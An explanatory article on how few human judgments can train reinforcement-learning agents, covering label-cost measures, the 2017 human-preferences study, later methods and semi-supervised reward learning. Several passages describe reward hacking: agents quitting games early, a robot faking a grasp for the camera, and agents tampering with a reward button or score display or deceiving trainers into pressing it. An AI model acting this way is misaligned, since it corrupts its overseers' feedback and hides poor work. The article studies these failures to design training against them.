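# How few human judgments can train an AI agent, and whether the saving carries over to recursive oversight

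## Why human judgment is scarce in training, and how its use is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what it did, and shifts toward behavior that brings more reward. Engineers have used the method to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so people judge the agent's behavior instead, and training on their judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An agent may take tens of millions of actions during training, but a person can judge only a few thousand in a working day. Research on feedback efficiency tries to get good behavior from those few thousand judgments. Needing fewer judgments also matters in recursive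 oversight, a family of proposals in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, though it is much less clear how well the reductions carry over.

### How an agent learns from rewards

An agent's policy is the part that chooses what to do. At each step, the policy takes in the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. For example, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses a car-racing game in which the state is the image of the track and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking. The game gives ten points for each new patch of track and takes one away for driving on the grass. One complete attempt is called an episode, and in this game it lasts 1,000 steps.

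The agent should do well over the whole episode and not just at the next step, so training aims at the sum of the rewards, called the return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition, which amounts to

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest return on average.

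An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Some episodes go better than others, and the training algorithm makes the actions in the better ones slightly more likely before the agent tries again. The adjustments have to be small because an episode's return is a poor guide to the value of any one action. The car may have scored well despite a bad turn at step 300. It takes many episodes to distinguish turns that improve the score from turns that merely occurred in good episodes, which is why training takes millions of steps.

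The scarcity of human judgment is not a problem when a program can compute the reward, as it can for a game with a score. It is harder to write a reward formula for a robot that helps around the house. Formulas that look sensible can also reward the wrong behavior. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, an example of reward hacking. A person watching the agent would see at once that this was not the intended behavior.

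### What it would cost to score every step

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari video games for 50 million steps each. The contractors who judged the agents' behavior took three to five seconds per question. Suppose a person spent four seconds on every step:

50,000,000 steps × 4 seconds = 200,000,000 seconds ≈ 55,600 hours

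At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 years of full-time work for one agent learning one game.

Judging larger pieces reduces the work, but not enough to make covering the whole run practical. The contractors compared pairs of 25-step clips, so each answer covered 50 steps. Covering the whole run would still take a million comparisons and about 1,100 hours. The experimenters collected 5,500 comparisons per game, which cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55 percent of the run.

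The main obstacle to scoring everything by hand is the effort it takes, but Kaufmann and colleagues list two more. If the agent needs a score before it can continue, learning stops while the person thinks. People also find it hard to score consistently, so a 7 in the morning may not mean the same as a 7 in the afternoon. This is one reason researchers often ask for a comparison, a judgment of which of two behaviors is better.

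With language models, the units are bigger. An episode is one answered question, or one task that the model works on using tools. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 answers of up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) each. *ToolAnchor* (2026), on training models to use tools, also has 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks per step, with up to 100 turns in each attempt.

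How long a person would need to judge such an attempt depends on the task. A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, but in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, experts needed over an hour on average to grade one comparison of finished work. At that rate, a single training step that pairs off 512 attempts and compares each pair once would require over 256 hours of grading.

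### Why labels go out of date

A label is one human judgment used for training, and in some fields labels keep. Once someone has marked a photograph as a cat, researchers can train one image classifier after another on it. Paul Christiano pointed out in *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, that judgments of a model's own output do not keep in this way. The post is an early statement of the whole problem. (Christiano's posts of 2016 speak of "AI control" where people now say alignment: getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want.)

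Christiano gives the example of a system that answers questions. People could write a large set of good answers, and any later system could learn from the same set. But imitation treats every other answer as equally wrong, and it pushes the system to answer as a person would, even on subjects where it could outdo its reviewers. People could instead score the system's own answers. Those scores fit the goal better, but each one concerns a particular answer. Answers differ between systems and change as a system trains, so people have to keep scoring. An agent that moves through an environment raises the same difficulty, because each policy leads to different situations.

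*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared two ways of using labels to train a language model. The offline method collects all the labels on the starting model's answers before training. The online method updates the model after each batch of 64 labels and collects the next batch on the updated model's answers. Offline training improved the model, so old labels are still useful, but the strongest online version reached the same quality with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. Fresh labels explain only part of that difference, because the strongest version also chose informative pairs of answers to label. Still, the result is consistent with the Atari work, where agents did poorly when all the labels came from the beginning of training.

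Christiano listed three remedies: train an evaluator to predict the person's ratings, ask only about the cases most likely to be informative, and learn from unlabeled data alongside the labels. Christiano also thought comparisons might stay useful longer than scores, since a scoring scale needs constant adjustment as the system improves. The motive was partly strategic, because Christiano expected training schemes with more human involvement to be preferable for control, and such schemes are unlikely to be adopted if every hour of involvement is expensive.

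### Four measures of feedback efficiency

Feedback efficiency is the performance an agent reaches for a given amount of human input. Researchers count that input in different ways, and the choice of count can reverse how two training methods rank.

In an invented example, a laboratory uses two methods to train a simulated robot to load a dishwasher, and both trained robots succeed in 90 percent of attempts. Each training run lasts 10,000 episodes, and each episode has 200 steps, or ten seconds of video. In run A, a rater watches two whole episodes and picks the better one, repeating this 1,000 times at 30 seconds a choice. In run B, the rater marks 4,000 clips of 20 steps as good or bad, at three seconds each. An older method needs 5,000 labels to produce an equally good robot.

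| Measure | Run A: whole episodes compared | Run B: short clips marked |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Label fraction | up to 20% of steps | up to 4% of steps |
| Human time | 8 h 20 min | 3 h 20 min |
| Saving in labels against the older method | 5-fold | 1.25-fold |

By the number of labels, run A is four times as efficient. By the clock it is two and a half times worse.

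The number of labels is easy to report, and it is a fair measure when two methods use the same kind of question. But it can also fall for reasons that have little to do with better learning. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) describes an agent that consults people every 1, 15, 100 or 500 episodes. Consulting them less often uses fewer labels, but the policy then needs more steps to reach a good solution. That trade-off makes sense in a simulator, where steps are easy to run, but it might not on a physical robot.

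The label fraction is the share of the agent's behavior that a person judged. It shows how much the agent had to learn without a direct human verdict, but it is a weak measure of how much work the rater did. If run A's robot practiced for 100,000 episodes on the same 1,000 comparisons, its label fraction would drop from 20 percent to 2 percent, but the rater would do the same amount of work. Fractions from different settings are also hard to compare. In the basic online method that Asghari and colleagues describe, the model writes 16 answers to a question and the rater sees two; the model then trains on an equal number of further questions that no rater sees. The rater therefore sees one answer in 16, or about 6 percent. The Atari figure of 0.55 percent counts steps in a video game instead of answers, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which method makes better use of a person.

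Even within a single project, reducing the label count can conflict with reducing the label fraction. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that with longer clips, the reward model (the network that learns to predict human judgments) learned more per clip but less per frame.

Human time is usually what a laboratory pays for, and Kazantzidis and colleagues argue for plotting results against it. They timed people who labeled the car-racing game. A quick label, such as "good" or "unsafe", took 1.66 seconds on average, and a comparison took 7.09 seconds. Their best agent trained on quick labels needed 2,205 of them; the best one trained on plain comparisons needed 500. Counted as labels, that is more than a fourfold saving. In time it is 61 minutes against 59. (Comparisons still came out ahead in the study, because they produced better driving.)

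Even a measure of human time has to specify whether waiting counts. ReQueST, an earlier method that the same study tested, needed 102 minutes of answering for its best agent, plus about 242 minutes of waiting for the computer to generate new clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues removed most of the wait by having the user drive for about five minutes in a learned simulator and cutting the clips from that. For some interfaces, a label count hardly makes sense. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) gave people a map of the possible states and let them label whole regions at once. They judged the method by how well agents performed for the same labeling time, which seems the only fair comparison.

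The remaining measure is the number of labels a method needs to match a baseline. It gives the most quotable numbers, such as the tenfold saving Asghari and colleagues report, but these numbers depend heavily on the baseline. In the dishwasher example, run A's fivefold saving shrinks to 1.5-fold if the older method, properly tuned, needs only 1,500 labels. The saving also depends on the target performance. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match what the offline method achieves with a billion, a thousandfold saving, but this extends their curves well past the 200,000 labels they tested. Their labels also came from a large language model instead of human raters, so the experiment doesn't show how much human time the method would save.

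### Iterated amplification

All of these measures depend on a rater who can tell good behavior from bad. No single person can do this for some tasks, such as judging two rival designs for a city's transit system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification for such cases in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results into a better answer than the model could have given alone. Training then produces a new model that gives this combined answer directly. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model and harder questions.

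The human time required depends on how often the cycle needs input from the person, who must choose every subquestion and decide what to make of the replies. In the 2018 experiments, answering one question took between three and ten calls to whatever played the person's part. Those experiments used small algorithmic puzzles, which ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples to master. If a person had to work through examples on that scale, it would again take decades. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that a human need not take part every time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained a model, the human predictor, to imitate the person's decisions. But the predictor has to respond to the main model's answers, which change as that model learns, so it needs fresh examples throughout training.

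## Training an agent from a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons

The Atari experiments in the previous section come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint study by OpenAI and DeepMind. Some earlier methods could learn only while a person was watching and giving feedback, which is impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours of play to learn well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on a person's answers and used it to score all the behavior that nobody watched. Researchers had already tried this on small problems, and two of the three reviewers for the NIPS 2017 conference, which accepted the study, thought the method added little to the earlier work. The advance was mostly in scale. Earlier agents had about four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while the new ones had dozens or played video games from screen images.

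### Three processes that run in parallel

The policy and the reward model are separate neural networks, and both start out untrained. Three processes then run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the reward model gives every step a score. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total of these scores.
2. A program cuts pairs of short clips from the policy's behavior and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair.
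3. The reward model trains on the person's answers, and the policy starts using the updated scores.

The processes run without waiting for each other, so the agent keeps practicing while the person thinks. This removes one obstacle to scoring by hand, which is that learning stops until the score arrives.

Each clip lasts 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in the Atari games and 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot) in the simulated robot tasks. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards only the "can't tell" answers.

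The researchers tried to make these answers the agent's only source of information about the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since the reward model could have learned to read it. They also hid the ends of episodes, because a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling matters.

### Turning answers into rewards

The person says only which clip is better, but the policy needs a number at every step. The link between the two is a formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

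P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of clips A and B. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess uses Elo ratings similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

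Suppose the reward model predicts 0.08 per step for a 25-step clip A and 0.04 per step for clip B. The sums are 2 and 1, so

P(A preferred) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73

Only the gap between the sums matters. Sums of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

Training compares this prediction with the person's choice using the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the person picks A, −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if they pick B, and the average of the two for a tie. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over the collected answers. If the person picked B, it raises the rewards predicted for B's steps and lowers those for A's. This change is larger than the one for picking A would be, because the model gave B a lower probability.

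The person compares whole clips and never marks the moment that made one better. In Pong, they will consistently prefer clips in which the paddle returns the ball to clips in which it misses. The network can fit all those answers only by giving more reward to the steps that the preferred clips have in common. This is how a few thousand comparisons can produce a score for each of 50 million steps.

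People also press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a gap of 10 between the sums makes the weaker clip's chance of winning about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip would produce a loss of 10. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. In the worked example, this only lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. But it also keeps the weaker clip's chance from falling below 5 percent, so the loss from a slip can't exceed about 3.

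With only a few hundred answers, a neural network can easily memorize them instead of learning what they have in common. The researchers held back about 37 percent of the answers to check for this and adjusted the training when the network did much worse on them. They also trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and used the average as the reward. (The disagreement among the three helped the program to decide which clips to show.)

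The formula has remained standard. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses it but warns that real raters may be irrational in ways the formula doesn't describe, which could make the learned reward less accurate. For example, a rater who always favors the flashier clip is making a consistent error, which an allowance for random slips doesn't correct.

### A falling rate of questions

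The reward model has to be reasonable from the start, or the policy will learn the wrong thing early. It also has to stay accurate as the policy improves and reaches new situations. The researchers balanced these needs by asking for many comparisons early and fewer later.

In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy. After that, the rate of questions fell every five million steps, roughly in proportion to 5 / (5 + T), where T is the number of steps so far in millions. Over a run of 50 million steps, the rate falls to half its initial value in the second block of five million, a third in the third block, and a tenth in the last. If 5,000 comparisons follow this schedule exactly, about 1,700 fall in the first tenth of the run and about 170 in the last. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones had enough influence.

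In the robot tasks, an even larger share of all comparisons, a quarter, came from an untrained policy at the start. With human raters the schedule was only approximate, because the contractors chose their own hours.

### Results on robots and video games

The first tests used eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged "hopper" or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. Each task has a built-in reward formula, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to grade it. For comparison, they trained other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels. A program made each label by checking which clip had earned more reward under the formula, so these labels were always correct.

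Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. At five seconds per comparison, the labeling took less than an hour per task. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful. They were more useful on the ant task, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer an ant that was standing upright. The human results deserve less confidence than the synthetic ones because each comes from a single run rather than an average of five, and one of the researchers did the labeling on two of the eight tasks.

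With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the labels contain no information beyond that reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave some credit to behavior that usually comes just before a success. One of the NIPS reviewers found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The conference version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* adds that the cause may be the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration. If either is the cause, the result is not much evidence about the value of labels.

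The Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and the results ranged from better than ordinary reinforcement learning to failure. On most games, human labels did about as well as error-free synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often they only matched a synthetic set 40 percent smaller, or about 3,300 labels. Rater error or disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run could explain the gap.

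With 3,300 perfect synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a good deal but never reached that level, even with perfect labels.

In Qbert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colors. The agent eventually played well with synthetic labels, but with human labels it never got past the first level. The researchers thought the short clips might be confusing. If so, the problem was the clips people were asked to compare, and more comparisons of the same kind might not have helped.

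In Enduro, a racing game, however, the agent trained on human comparisons beat one that used the same learning algorithm with the real score. The player scores by overtaking, and an agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. Human raters preferred clips in which the car was getting closer to passing. Another of the NIPS reviewers suspected that people generally judge how promising a situation looks, not just what the agent earned during the clip. If that's right, a human comparison can contain information that the game's own score lacks. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the Enduro result superhuman in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work. They were also blunter than the paper about the failures, writing that the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

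The researchers then tried behaviors for which no reward formula existed. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. A simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the car to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers did the labeling for all three. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that staff also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting flip was less elegant.

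### Clip length, and comparisons against scores

The researchers also used synthetic labels to test parts of the method by changing them one at a time. In one test on the robot tasks, they shortened the clips to a single frame. Performance dropped sharply, and they concluded that they would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it.

A longer clip shows more behavior but takes longer to watch. The researchers found that with very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so cutting a clip below one or two seconds saved hardly any labor. For longer clips, the time per answer grew steadily with length. They chose the shortest clips for which this held. This makes sense if the aim is to save human time, and it explains why they didn't simply minimize the number of comparisons or frames.

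Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The synthetic rater gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information. This is probably because rewards on these tasks vary greatly in size, which makes them hard to predict, while predicting a comparison only requires getting the order right. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better. The researchers had reduced each Atari reward to little more than its sign, so differences in size weren't a problem.

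This test used perfect scores, so it does not address the main argument for comparisons, which is that people find it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. The car-racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues comes closer to testing that, since it plots results against the time that human answers take. After 20 minutes of labeling, every method that used comparisons produced considerably better driving than the one that used quick labels. Plain comparisons had no clear effect on safety, which the study measured by how often the car went onto the grass. Only a version that also asked people why they made their choice clearly improved safety, and only after 40 minutes.

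### The "less than 1 percent" claim

According to the abstract of the 2017 study, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with the environment. That fits the earlier calculation that a person saw 0.55 percent of the steps in the Atari games. But this share overstates how much the person told the agent, because each answer required viewing 50 steps. The agent received one judgment for every 9,100 steps, or about ten minutes of play.

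The same calculation gives a different result for two of the new behaviors. According to OpenAI, the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. The level-driving figure counts each frame in the researchers' total as one step.

| Training run | Comparisons | Behavior shown to a person | Total behavior | Share shown | Experience per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game | 5,500 | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% | 10 minutes |
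| Level driving in Enduro | 1,300 | 65,000 steps | 4 million steps | 1.6% | 3.4 minutes |
| Backflip | 900 | 45 minutes | 70 hours | 1.1% | 4.7 minutes |

The two runs that used the fewest labels had the highest label fractions, both slightly over 1 percent, because they were shorter. The abstract's claim is right for the Atari games, but the low percentage is due as much to the length of those runs as to how few labels the method needs.

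The abstract on the conference's web page for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives a different figure, "about 0.1%", and Leike and colleagues used the same number in DeepMind's announcement. Neither source shows a calculation. The web abstract probably comes from another draft, because it contains a sentence missing from the published one. The number looks like a rounded version of a claim in the paper's conclusion, that a reward model reduces the need for human interaction roughly a thousandfold. For the Atari runs it is too low by a factor of five, because a run of 50 million steps would reach 0.1% with 1,000 comparisons, and these had 5,500.

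### Was labeling already cheap enough?

According to a footnote in the study, one Atari run took about a day of training on a rented machine that cost $700 a month, or about $25 for the run. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, the researchers concluded that they were "hitting diminishing returns" on further reductions in labeling.

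The arithmetic supports them to a limited extent. Cutting the number of labels tenfold would reduce the total from $61 to about $29, and cutting it a thousandfold would save less than $4 more.

For anyone developing the method at the time, including people outside the original team, labels took little time and money compared with failed runs and debugging. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), the engineer Rahtz describes rebuilding the system as a side project. The work took eight months instead of the expected three and used about $850 of computing, which by the original team's figures would have paid for the labels for about 23 runs. Training was so unstable that one setup, which had seemed to work, succeeded in only one of three repeated runs. Rahtz's code page, *learning from human preferences*, lists an agent trained to play Pong from synthetic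 comparisons and one trained to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human comparisons.

But the conclusion depends on prices. If computing became ten times cheaper, labor would make up $36 of a total of $38.50, and using fewer labels would be almost the only way to save money. Labor can also cost far more than it did here. Experts in the GDPval benchmark took over an hour for each comparison. At that speed, 5,500 comparisons would cost about $40,000 even at the minimum wage, and experts charge much more.

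The researchers seem to have disagreed among themselves. Leike and two colleagues who also worked on the study wrote in the same month that several hundred to several thousand comparisons was still too many for real-world problems. The conference version of the paper omits both the footnote and the remark about diminishing returns.

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught the hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in the original study. They made two main changes.

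The first concerned the start of training, when an untrained agent mostly twitches and falls over, so a person comparing two clips of it can teach it little. Lee and colleagues let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before asking for any comparisons, and rewarded it more the further it got from situations it had already been in. This reward needed no human input, and by the time the questions began, the clips showed a range of behaviors.

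The other change was to reuse old experience. The 2017 algorithms learned from recent behavior and then discarded it, partly because changes to the reward model made old scores out of date. Lee and colleagues stored everything the agent had done and rescored it after each update to the reward model, so the agent could keep learning from it.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent given the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method performed worse than its own version given the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. In a test on a four-legged robot, rescoring old experience greatly improved performance by itself, and exploring first improved it further.

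The backflip comparison, 900 labels against 50, is only approximate. The 2017 hopper did a series of flips and landed upright each time, while Lee and colleagues report only that theirs performed a backflip, and nobody scored the two against each other. The researchers were the raters in both cases. But a looser standard alone can't explain an eighteenfold difference. The diminishing returns of 2017 were financial, on tasks where an answer cost less than a cent, and the method still used far more labels than the minimum that could work.

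### Why these tasks suited the method

Each answer took so little effort because a second or two of video was usually enough to tell good behavior from bad. Contractors were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. That works for a car overtaking or a robot falling over, but it wouldn't work for a chess move whose point becomes clear twenty moves later. Qbert suggests that even a simple game can be hard to judge from such short clips.

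The raters also needed no expertise. For each robot, they got a sentence or two on what to look for, such as whether the middle of the hopper was moving to the right. For each Atari game, they got a short guide and were told to play for five minutes first. OpenAI warned that an agent trained this way can be only as good as the rater's sense of what looks right. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. The fix was easy because they could tell that the robot wasn't really grasping the object.

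Finally, the agents could practice much faster than real time. Fifty million steps of an Atari game, at 15 steps per second, would take 39 days in real time, but took about one day on the rented machine. A physical robot can't be sped up like that. Even the 70 hours of practice behind the backflip would mean almost three days of nonstop hopping and falling, and a program would have to get the robot back on its feet after each fall.

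### Later changes to the method

The 2017 results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the basic arrangement of a policy, a reward model and a stream of comparisons. Much of the later work has tried to give the agent a head start so that it has less to learn from the comparisons. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of expert play. Others have first trained the reward model on similar tasks, or taught the agent how its environment behaves before collecting any comparisons. *UBP2* (2026) describes several of these methods and points out that they depend on outside data. Its own method starts without any, which the paper presents as a more realistic test.

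Some studies have used pretrained models instead of people to make the comparisons. *MAPL* (2026), on teaching legged robots to walk, describes this line of work and combines several such models, each of which judges one aspect of the movement, such as stability or smoothness. A new task then needs no human labels, but the agent can learn only what those models can judge.

Experiments with human raters are still small. In *LEMUR* (2026), two people each gave 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes to train a simulated cheetah. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement, and a single training run produced policies for both preferences. The raters were researchers on the project, as in the 2017 backflip experiment, so they already knew the method and the task.

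*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics studies replace the human rater with a program that uses the true reward, because people cost too much. Many published savings in human labels are therefore savings in synthetic labels.

Using a program's labels in place of human ones may not distort the results much on tasks like these. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on both kinds of label across seven sets of recorded robot behavior. The average score was 78.6 with the program's labels and 75.5 with human ones. Most of the gap came from one walking task, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. On the four manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or a drawer, the scores differed by at most two points. The raters for those four had no background in robotics,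 but anyone can see whether a door is open, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that raters might judge wrongly.

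## Learning from episodes that nobody has scored

The reward model in the Atari experiments scored behavior that no person had watched. In May 2016, a year before that study, Christiano had described the general problem in a post called *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. An agent attempts a task many times and earns a reward for every attempt, but it sees the reward for only a few. It still has to do well on all of them. An ordinary algorithm can discard the unlabeled episodes, but it then learns very slowly. Christiano wanted to know how much an agent could learn from those episodes, partly because a good method could serve as a component of ALBA, a forerunner of iterated amplification.

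### The price of a label

Christiano described two versions of the problem. In one, every episode has the same small chance of getting a label. In the other, the agent chooses which episodes to have labeled. It can request labels where they would be most informative, and there are many rules for deciding where that is. Random labels have the advantage of giving a fair sample of the agent's behavior, including episodes that the agent wrongly expects to have gone well.

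To compare learners, Christiano suggested a cost of N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F is the number with feedback. Suppose an ordinary learner masters a task in 20,000 episodes, all labeled, and a frugal learner needs a million episodes but only 1,000 labels:

Ordinary: 20,000 + 1000 × 20,000 = 20,020,000

Frugal: 1,000,000 + 1000 × 1,000 = 2,000,000

The frugal learner costs a tenth as much as the ordinary learner, even though it practices 50 times as much. Practice now accounts for half of its cost, so eliminating its labels could at best halve the total. This ranking assumes that a label costs as much as 1000 episodes. If a label cost less than about 52 episodes, as it might on a physical robot, the ordinary learner would be cheaper.

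### Four uses for an unlabeled episode

The most obvious use is to estimate the missing reward with a predictor trained on the labeled episodes, as the Atari agents did.

Estimated rewards can also reduce variance, so that judging a policy depends less on luck. Suppose a policy's rewards vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10. The average of 100 labeled episodes then has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1. Suppose the agent also has 10,000 unlabeled episodes and a predictor whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. It can average the predictions over the unlabeled episodes, then correct the result by the predictor's average error on the labeled ones. The average has a standard error of about 10/√10,000 = 0.1 and the correction has one of 2/√100 = 0.2, which combine to √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Reaching that precision with labels alone would take about 2,000 labeled episodes.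 The correction also cancels any general tendency of the predictor to score too high or too low, but only if the labeled episodes are a random sample.

Unlabeled episodes also show how the environment behaves. A robot can learn that a pushed cup slides, and that a cup pushed too far falls off the table, without anyone telling it whether falling is bad. It can then use a single label on a broken cup to learn something about every action that leads to a broken cup.

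Finally, the agent can learn a reward for each step from labels on whole episodes, much as the Atari reward model did from whole clips. It then gets feedback during an unlabeled episode, not just at the end.

### Cheap signals as evidence

Suppose a person trains a household robot by pressing a button when it does well. In the usual design, the button press is the reward. A capable robot would then have a reason to press the button itself, or to flatter or deceive the person into pressing it.

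In Christiano's alternative, the true reward is a slow and careful judgment, which the person makes for only a few episodes. The button still works in every episode, but a press is only evidence of what the careful judgment would be. If the robot presses its own button, the press is no longer evidence of how well it cleaned the kitchen, and a good learner would stop relying on it.

A game with a score display that the agent can tamper with would test this. The experimenter keeps the true score and reveals it after a few episodes. An agent that takes the display as its goal will learn to change it, while one that takes it as evidence of the true score should use it while it is accurate and ignore it after tampering.

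The agent can learn the difference only from labels on episodes with tampering, though. If one episode in a thousand is chosen at random for labeling, an agent that has discovered how to tamper will do so about a thousand times, on average, before a label exposes it. That is tolerable in a game, but not where a single episode could do serious damage. An agent that chooses which episodes get labeled might never choose one with tampering.

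In February 2016, Christiano had already proposed extending the idea to several kinds of label, each taking more human time than the last. For a program that writes summaries, these might be 100,000 one-second clicks from readers, 2,000 one-minute ratings, and 30 one-hour checks against the sources. Each kind takes about 30 hours of human time in total. The learner uses the checks to learn when a rating is misleading, and the ratings to learn when a click is. Checking all 100,000 summaries for an hour each would take 50 people about a year. The weak point is the small number of checks, because 30 can't reveal many different ways for a rating to go wrong.

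### Tests on simulated robots

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, built what they describe as the first practical algorithm for solving the problem with large neural networks. In their version of the problem, the reward is missing from whole situations instead of random episodes. For example, a simulated cheetah gets rewards when it practices jumping a 0.2-meter wall but none when it faces a 0.5-meter wall.

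The agent first learns the task where rewards are available, and the program records its successful behavior. The agent then practices in the new situations. The program repeatedly adjusts a reward function so that the recorded behavior scores higher than the agent's current behavior, and the agent tries to raise its score. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from examples of good behavior. The examples usually come from a human expert, but here they come from the agent's own past.

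The researchers compared this method, S3G, with an agent that never practiced in the new situations, one that practiced there with rewards from an ordinary predictor, and one that received the true reward there. The table gives success rates across a wide range of conditions.

| Task | No practice in new situations | Predicted rewards | S3G | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
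| Reach with an arm of varying weight | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Cheetah jumps a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a version of the arm task that used camera images, S3G raised success from 69 to 92 percent. On two of the tasks in the table, the ordinary predictor did worse than no extra practice, so unlabeled episodes can hurt when the estimated rewards are wrong. Oddly, S3G beat the true reward on the same two tasks. Finn and colleagues think its learned reward gave the agent better guidance along the way. But the true reward also did worse than no extra practice on the obstacle task, so results with the true reward are a poor guide to the best achievable result.

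The arm task used 200 labeled attempts, and S3G added 900 unlabeled ones. Christiano's measure rose by less than half a percent, from 200,200 to 201,100, while performance improved by 23 percentage points.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used recordings instead of live practice. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes of a simulated robot arm for each of four tasks, such as stacking a toy banana, and used half of them to learn a reward from camera images. Labels marked every moment of 16 to 47 successful episodes per task as solved or unsolved. A predictor trained on those labels alone gave uneven results. The researchers then added the thousands of unlabeled episodes and treated every moment in them as a failure. This mislabeled some successes, but the resulting policies came close to ones trained on the true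 reward. Using eight times as many labels made little difference.

Labeling takes less effort when people mark only that an episode succeeded at some point. With 181 to 371 of these labels per task, the best method did about as well. It started from the assumption that success comes late in an episode, then refined that estimate over several rounds.

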